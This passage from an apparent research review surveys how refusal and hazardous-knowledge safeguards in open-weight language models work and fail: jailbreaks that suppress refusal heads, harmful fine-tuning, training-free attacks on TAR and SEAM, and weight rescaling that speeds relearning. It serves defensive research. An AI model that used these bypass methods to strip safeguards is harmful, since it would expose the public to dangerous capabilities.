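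REX also removed a good deal of harmless biology. After cleanup, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on the biology and health subjects in MMLU, compared with 85.8% for the version that had only undergone RMU. On all other subjects, the two scored 83.2% and 84.2%. The method had located knowledge of biology in general, and the dangerous part was not separate from the rest.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares targeted, random and whole-model removal of hazardous knowledge after relearning. Guo and colleagues made that comparison for knowledge about athletes, Chen and colleagues made it for WMDP but without relearning, and Jin and colleagues ran their random control only before fine-tuning. A decisive experiment would use the same unlearning method in all three cases and change the same number of weights in the targeted and random cases. If targeted removal lasts longer than random removal,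 location matters. If the two last equally long, and both outlast whole-model removal, the advantage comes from changing fewer weights.

The three versions would also need to start with similar levels of forgetting and general ability. Otherwise, a method that unlearns more aggressively may look robust only because the model has more to relearn or has been damaged. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves the model after every round of unlearning, then compares versions with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material and similar loss on ordinary text. Such limits can change the results considerably. When *RepSelect* (2026) capped the damage to other abilities, NPO and RMU hardly reduced the probability of correct WMDP answers in Llama-3.1-8B.

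Relearning should be measured as a curve over time. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models eventually regained the knowledge after every method it tested, so the methods differed only in how long this took. A model could also seem robust when retrained only on ordinary material but regain most of the forgotten content when the data included some of it. Testing on facts absent from the retraining data, as Guo and colleagues did, would show whether the old knowledge had survived. The best baseline would be a model of the same design that had never seen the material, because its curve would show how long it takes to learn the material from scratch.

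## Whether refusal can be made harder to bypass with prompts

Most people who try to bypass a model's refusal can change the prompt but not the weights. They can disguise a request, present it as fiction or have a program try thousands of wordings. Each account of refusal suggests a different defense against them. If refusal depends on a few attention heads, training could spread it over more. If it depends on a small set of MLP weights, an edit could strengthen those. If the model recognizes harm but fails to refuse, a defense could make recognition lead to refusal more reliably. Any of these defenses could appear to work just by making the model refuse more of everything, so jailbreak results are hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

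### Spreading refusal over more heads

The main attempt to spread refusal is a 2025 study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. For each harmful prompt, the researchers measured how much of each head's output $O_h$ at the last token lay along the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Because of the absolute value, heads that oppose refusal can score highly too.

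Disabling the highest-scoring heads in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made harmful replies much more common, as judged by Llama Guard 3 on 50 harmful requests. The study's examples come from models with 20 to 50 heads disabled, roughly 2% to 5% of the total, so "a few" means more heads here than in Zhou's work, where flattening three was enough. With about 200 heads disabled, replies became very short or incoherent.

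Jailbreaks seem to weaken such heads too. On several kinds of jailbreak prompt, the eight highest-scoring heads together contributed less along the refusal direction than on the plain request. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that successful jailbreaks suppressed about 20 heads in each of two Llama models. Pushing the outputs of eight of these heads away from refusal raised attack success on plain harmful requests from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Llama-2-7B. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%. Suppressing a few heads can therefore cause compliance, though pushing a head's output against refusal is a stronger intervention than disabling it.

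The two studies disagree about where the important heads are. The 2025 study found them mostly in middle and later layers, while Yin, Han and Li found that most of the suppressed ones were in the first four. The 2025 training method, head dropout, doesn't need to settle this because it treats all heads alike. While the model trains on harmful requests, the method switches each head off with probability $\beta$ and scales up the rest:

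$$\tilde{O}_h = \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h, \qquad m_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

The study used a $\beta$ of 0.5, so about half the heads stayed on and their outputs doubled. Because the active half kept changing, the model couldn't rely on the same few heads for every refusal. Each model was trained on 256 harmful instructions with its own responses, plus ordinary instructions, for which all heads stayed on. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies before and after training.

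| Class of attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary search for wordings | 38 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.7 |
| Evolutionary search, second version | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| Optimized suffix | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Search guided by the model's probabilities | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

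After training, disabling the top-scoring heads also raised harmful replies much more slowly, so refusal had become less concentrated. The models lost little usefulness. None dropped more than 2.5 points on any of seven ability tests, and refusal rates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, although Llama-2 already refused 79% of these requests before training.

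The study doesn't show that spreading refusal caused the improvement, because it compared the trained models only with the originals, not with models given the same fine-tuning without dropout. Ten passes through the training data could have helped even without dropout. Using different data, *HARC* found that ordinary fine-tuning on refusals cut average attack success from 43% to 16% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 26% in Qwen2.5-7B. But this fine-tuning also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, which head dropout did not, so dropout may contribute something. No later study seems to have replicated the result or made the missing comparison.

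Weakening heads that oppose refusal is another option. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) found heads in Llama-2-7B-chat whose removal lowered attack success.

### Editing a small set of MLP weights

In *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) strengthened refusal of one category of request at a time. They began with pairs of prompts on the same topic, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each part of the MLP output matrices affected whether the reply began like a refusal. In most cases they kept the top 15%, which they call a circuit. They didn't consider attention weights, so their results can't show whether editing MLP layers works better than editing attention layers.

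They then trained two copies of the model, changing only the circuit, which typically contained less than 5% of all weights. One copy learned to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and the other learned to begin with compliance. The difference between the copies, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, was added to the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

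If a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.52 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the complying copy, an $\alpha$ of 2 changes it to 0.56.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six Llama and Gemma models on five categories: crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the original models refused 1% to 65% of requests in the target category, and the edited models refused 24% to 94%. The edited models also refused 1% to 10.6% of harmless prompts, up from at most 1.4%. A similar edit that wasn't limited to the circuit raised refusals of harmless prompts above 10% in about half the combinations. For crime in Llama-3.2-3B, the model refused about 80% of harmful requests after either edit, but it refused 1.8% of harmless prompts after the circuit edit and 37.4% after the unrestricted one.

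This comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights and how much came from changing fewer of them. In a better control, the lowest-ranked parts were edited instead. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Category | Gemma-3-4B, top-ranked | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, top-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, lowest-ranked |
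| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
| Hate | 86.4 / 1.0 | 89.2 / 1.6 | 79.2 / 1.0 | 59.0 / 1.2 |
| Health | 47.2 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 36.4 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Legal | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 0.2 |
| Sexual | 93.8 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 15.4 | 52.0 / 6.2 | 12.8 / 1.0 |

In four of the five categories, editing the parts of Gemma that the search ranked least relevant to refusal made it refuse harmful requests at least as often as editing the top-ranked parts did. Refusal can therefore be trained into parts that the search ranked as unimportant to it. The top-ranked parts do seem to help the model refuse selectively. But the two edits often differed in how strongly they increased refusal, and a weaker edit to the lowest-ranked parts might have been more selective too.

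The edited models also refused more often on SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests. The original Gemma-3-4B refused 63% of the prompts tested, and its edited versions refused 66% to 86%. The original Llama-3.2-3B refused 68%, and its edited versions refused 70% to 83%. The crime edit also raised Gemma's refusals of legal questions from 20% to 80%, which suggests that the circuits are less specific to one category than intended. The largest loss of ability came from the crime edit to Llama-3.2-3B, which lowered its MMLU score from 61.7% to 55.7%.

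None of these tests used jailbreaks. They show that a small edit can make a model refuse plain requests it used to answer, but the model might still answer disguised ones. The harmless prompts were also general, which makes them easier to tell from harmful requests than the borderline prompts that usually cause over-refusal.

### Connecting recognition to refusal

Weng's group concludes that safety may require stronger refusal writing as well as better recognition of harm. Role-play jailbreaks are a good test case because the harmful request often remains explicit in the prompt. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones and placed both in four role-play settings. Across four models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 41–99% to about 10% or less.

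To see what happened to the harm signal, they took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in the residual stream, first without role-play ($r$) and then with it ($\delta$), and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the original difference is still at full strength. If $r$ is (2, 0) and $\delta$ is (0.2, 1), $\rho$ is 0.1, so only a tenth of the difference remains. In the late layers of three models, when role-play had overcome a refusal, the harm signal was mostly intact at the request ($\rho$ of 0.75 to 0.80) but weak at the tokens just before the reply (0.09 to 0.14). When the model still refused, $\rho$ at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

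Restoring the signal at those last tokens brought refusal back, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the residual stream towards its average value on prompts without the fictional scenario. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose by 59 points for harmful requests and 34 points for their harmless counterparts. In Gemma-2-9B, the edit mostly made the model refuse everything, with refusals rising by 75 points for harmful requests and 87 points for harmless ones.

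Results from Siu and colleagues suggest why indiscriminately strengthening what MLP layers write could have the same effect. In the first half of the network, attention was more selective than the MLP layers, which generally pushed towards refusal about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Amplifying those MLP layers would therefore raise refusal of both kinds of prompt. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert who used the system for safety fine-tuning found that emphasizing one group of neurons caused more over-refusal than emphasizing another.

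*HARC* avoids this problem by training on harmful and harmless prompts together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the residual stream's cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, each measured at that direction's own token position. On harmful prompts, the training penalizes the model if either falls below a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

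With a margin of 0.5 and similarities of 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, most of it because the refusal similarity is only 0.1. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either similarity is above zero. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because models often detected harm while writing an answer even when they had not detected it in the prompt.

The table shows average attack success over four classes of jailbreak and the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, both in percent. RepBend is another method that reshapes the residual stream.

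| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

HARC reduced attack success by nearly four-fifths in both models and also reduced refusals of these harmless prompts. It did better than fine-tuning on the same data, a kind of control the head-dropout study lacks. This is the best evidence that knowing how refusal works can improve a defense against prompt attacks. But HARC strengthens recognition as well as refusal, so the gain may not come from stronger refusal alone.

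The defense worked poorly against requests disguised as code, which still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen, compared with 35% and 42% before training. These prompts activated neither direction, so the training had almost no signal to strengthen. The evaluation didn't include attackers who knew about the defense.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and monitor its internal signals. Yin, Han and Li built a detector that reads harm signals from many components without further training. On ten test sets, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, was 0.89 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.80 for the model's own refusals and 0.88 for WildGuard, a separate safety model. In Llama-2-7B it scored only 0.75. A monitor can trigger an intervention, as Sentinel does when it adds a reminder. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*,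 a detector added the refusal direction only when it found harm. Against attacks that dictate how the reply begins, this cut the success rate from 98.2% to 3.3%, though mainly in models that don't use attention.

### Concentrated or spread refusal

Spreading refusal across more components should force an attacker to suppress more of them. Concentrating it in a small circuit could make it easier to inspect, since developers could test that circuit after each update and monitor it for the drop that jailbreaks cause. Kasliwal and colleagues make a similar argument for small edits, which are easier to audit because their location is known. But no study seems to have tested whether concentrated refusal is easier to monitor, and the detector that Yin, Han and Li built works well by reading many components.

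How hard refusal is to bypass with prompts may depend less on the number of components that carry it than on whether they respond to different cues. Suppose the toy model had 20 heads that all detect the word "bomb". Disabling one would change nothing, so refusal would look robust, but a prompt that avoided the word would activate none of them. Ablation tests how well refusal survives damage to the model, and a user who can only write prompts cannot directly cause that damage.

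HARC's training targets only a few directions in a few layers, yet the trained model withstood most of the prompts tested. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, which *HARC* attributes to that narrow focus. Spreading refusal more widely may therefore help more against changes to the weights than against prompts.

To decide between head dropout and updates limited to a small circuit, researchers could train four versions of the same model on the same data: one with each design, one with updates limited to an equal number of random weights, and one with no restriction. They should also include a method that doesn't target particular components, such as *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), which trains a model to refuse a disguised request as it would the plain one. Each version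 should be tuned to refuse the same share of borderline harmless requests. Attackers would then search for new prompts that bypass refusal in each version, with the same number of attempts and full knowledge of the defense.

If the head-dropout version resisted more attacks than the unrestricted one, spreading refusal would be worth its drawbacks. If they did equally well, the earlier gains would have come from the training data. To test whether one version is easier to inspect, researchers could monitor the same number of components in each and compare how many successful attacks were caught at the same false-alarm rate.

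## Which safeguards survive changes to the weights

Besides prompting a model, someone who has downloaded its weights can train it further, alter its activations while it runs or edit the weights directly. The developer can't monitor this or recall the copies. If refusal and harmful knowledge depend on at least partly different components, such a person could remove the refusal and keep the knowledge. Strengthening refusal would then help only while the refusal mechanism stayed in place.

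We can test this argument with attacks that teach a model little or nothing harmful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples. The model's replies to harmful requests then scored 0.93 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, which rewards answers that comply, give specifics and sound convincing. So few examples can't have supplied all the knowledge in the answers, as was also true when Orgad and colleagues retrained their pruned models. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, so the score is better evidence of general know-how than of expert knowledge in areas such as pathogens.

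### Freezing the weights that refusal needs

Fine-tuning on harmless text can remove refusal too. Wei and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on a few ordinary instructions. They also tested whether freezing the weights most important to refusal would prevent the loss of refusal. The table shows attack success, measured by phrase matching, after fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples.

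| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing weights helped when there were only 10 examples. With 50, it made almost no difference until two-thirds of the weights were frozen, and even then attack success fell only from 0.91 to 0.85.

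Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original refusal mechanism, as Lee and colleagues had proposed in their study of toxicity. They didn't test this, and the toy model shows another possibility. Suppose its MLP multiplier is frozen at 1.5. Fine-tuning could create a new pathway by training a later component to subtract 3 units from the refusal axis. It could also train the attention head to add nothing to the harm axis, leaving the frozen MLP with nothing to multiply. Either change would stop the model from refusing while leaving the frozen weights intact.

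Knowing which components carry refusal is therefore not enough to protect it. Freezing those components is also an option only for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, because anyone who holds the weights can unfreeze them.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the whole model hard to change in a harmful direction. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to both hazardous knowledge and refusal. They began with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that suppresses answers about biological weapons. They then repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measured how well the safeguard had survived, and adjusted the original weights $\theta$ to make it survive better:

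$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. The second term keeps the model's predictions and residual stream on ordinary text close to what they were. The two $\lambda$ values set how much weight each term gets.

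Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates this by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. For example, if an attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and the gradient step there would lower it by 0.02, TAR lowers the original weight from 0.50 to 0.48.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error, it learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For hazardous knowledge, training the model to be uncertain about the next token after the attack worked better and eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

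The tests used 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average over all the attacks.

| Safeguard | MMLU, unrelated subjects | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

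After the attacks, TAR suppressed 78% of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology, compared with 12% for RMU. But it also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by more than 12 points. It was weaker against some attacks that differed from those used in its training, including ones that train only a small set of added weights. *Deep Ignorance* cites two later evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

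TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, average attack success was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

A defense trained against simulated fine-tuning may also fail against other kinds of attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple, well-known methods that require no training could get past both TAR and SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. In their first test of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that received harmful replies rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These figures count a request if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM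 and 6% for TAR, so TAR offered real resistance in this test.

It offered much less protection in a later comparison, in which Kuo and colleagues also tested their own defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART simulates the removal of the refusal direction, measures how readily the weakened model writes harmful text, and changes the original weights to make that text less likely. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

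| Defense | After fine-tuning | After an attack without training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

SEAM gave little protection even against fine-tuning, the attack it was built to resist. ART simulates an attack that disables refusal, then penalizes harmful text, so it may weaken harmful generation as well as strengthen refusal. It helped against the simulated attack, but fine-tuning still restored the harmful answers. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Combining TAR and ART gave the most balanced protection, but each kind of attack still succeeded on more than 40% of requests.

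### Comparing defenses on equal terms

Researchers have tested defenses on different models, with different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same tests to all of them. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 40 trials per model and attack to search for the most damaging settings. To exclude attacks that only broke the model, they kept the most harmful version that lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU.

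Without this limit, the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so it would be of little use for anything difficult.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

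Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to the base model Llama-3-8B and the aligned models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level in the two aligned models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, and the attacked models still had an average harmfulness of at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect in the other two models.

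The defenses were more useful against mild tampering. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. With its settings also tuned for this attack, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could protect a customer whose fine-tuning data happens to include a few bad examples. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no version of Booster or TAR they tested brought the score below 0.82.

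All these defenses try to preserve refusal. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that had never learned the harmful material.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, the largest open test of that approach, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. It flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest filter left out every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to readmit some flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

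Two versions of the WMDP biology test measured what the models had learned. One is multiple choice and leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. Guessing gives 25% on both, and the table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
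| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| All flagged documents left out | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Some readmitted in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When the models couldn't compare the options, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. On multiple choice, the filtered models stayed about ten points above chance. They may have used general biology to rule out some options.

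The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. They report that filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge in filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

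Filtering had one clear weakness, which is that a model can lack a fact and still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant scientific abstract well when it was included in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was fine-tuned and then questioned with the document supplied.

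The researchers acknowledge that the resistance to fine-tuning is also limited in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand, so the main obstacle may be finding good training data. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for refusal. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained with it, perhaps because a model needs examples of harm to recognize it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this problem is limited to tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't require precise facts. Scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so leaving those documents out can keep a model from learning it. Selective gradient masking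 did about as well as filtering in a much smaller model, while deleting removable experts left most of the knowledge in place.

### Why missing information doesn't guarantee resistance

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that a model can lose every trace of some knowledge without becoming slow to relearn it. They measure traces by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. For filtering, it is zero if knowing the weights would tell you nothing about the particular set of harmful documents the developer left out.

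Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, $a$. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

At $a = 0$ the gradient is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves $a$ to 1, after which the model is always right. This works because the input already contains everything the task requires, and the model only needs to connect it to the output.

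With a second weight, two releases with equally little information can respond to training in opposite ways. Let the output be $abx$. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is always 0, and one step again solves the task. If $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, the output is also always 0, but changing either weight alone has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and gradient descent never learns anything.

The order of training can also change how fast a model relearns harmful answers, even when no information is removed. Suppose a weight starts at 0, one harmful example moves it to 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the example's label, and each later safe example halves it. After three safe examples, the weight is 0.0625 or −0.0625. Its sign still determines the label, but the model's output is further from the harmful answer, so relearning takes longer.

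In large models, attackers can exploit a similar freedom in how the weights are arranged. An attention head computes how much to attend to a token by multiplying a query by a key. Multiplying all the query weights by a number $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by it doesn't change the product:

$$(\alpha W_Q,\; \alpha^{-1} W_K)$$

The model gives the same outputs as before, but it can learn at a different speed. For example, a query of 2 and a key of 3 have a product of 6, and so do a query of 4 and a key of 1.5. To raise the product, gradient descent increases each number in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.1, the first pair becomes 2.3 and 3.2, with a product of 7.36. The second becomes 4.15 and 1.9, with a product of about 7.89. The same step therefore raises the second product more, although both started at 6.

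Rescaling doesn't change mutual information, so a guarantee based only on mutual information must hold even for the arrangement that learns fastest. The one-weight example shows that this arrangement may need only one step.

Rosati and colleagues then rescaled the query and key weights of two *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They fine-tuned each version on WMDP biology for 293 updates, with three random seeds.

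| Model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on held-out data | Median updates to reach 60% on training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training data. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model still had all its knowledge. So a difference in relearning speed doesn't by itself show that filtering removed anything. The same problem applies to unlearning. In a single run with a small language model, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover an unlearned ability from 280 to 25.

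The paper's introduction goes further and calls the filtered models' tamper resistance an artifact of how the weights were arranged. The experiment doesn't fully support this claim. On held-out data, which better tests recovered knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though this gap is uncertain because the experiment used three seeds. Only the filtered model was rescaled for speed, and a fairer test would give each model the rescaling that helps it most. The attack, 293 updates of plain gradient descent on benchmark material, was also very different from the 10,000 steps on scientific papers in *Deep Ignorance*.

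The paper's discussion is more careful and presents the result as a limit on what developers can guarantee, not as evidence that filtering is useless. Developers who claim tamper resistance should therefore test the fastest arrangement an attacker could easily find.

### What developers disclose

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously evaluate what their models can do with their safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally didn't publish quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

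OpenAI is a partial exception. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, they reported extensive attacks but not the number of examples or training steps, which makes the results hard to compare with other tests.

By mid-2025, several developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a released model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only learned not to state it.
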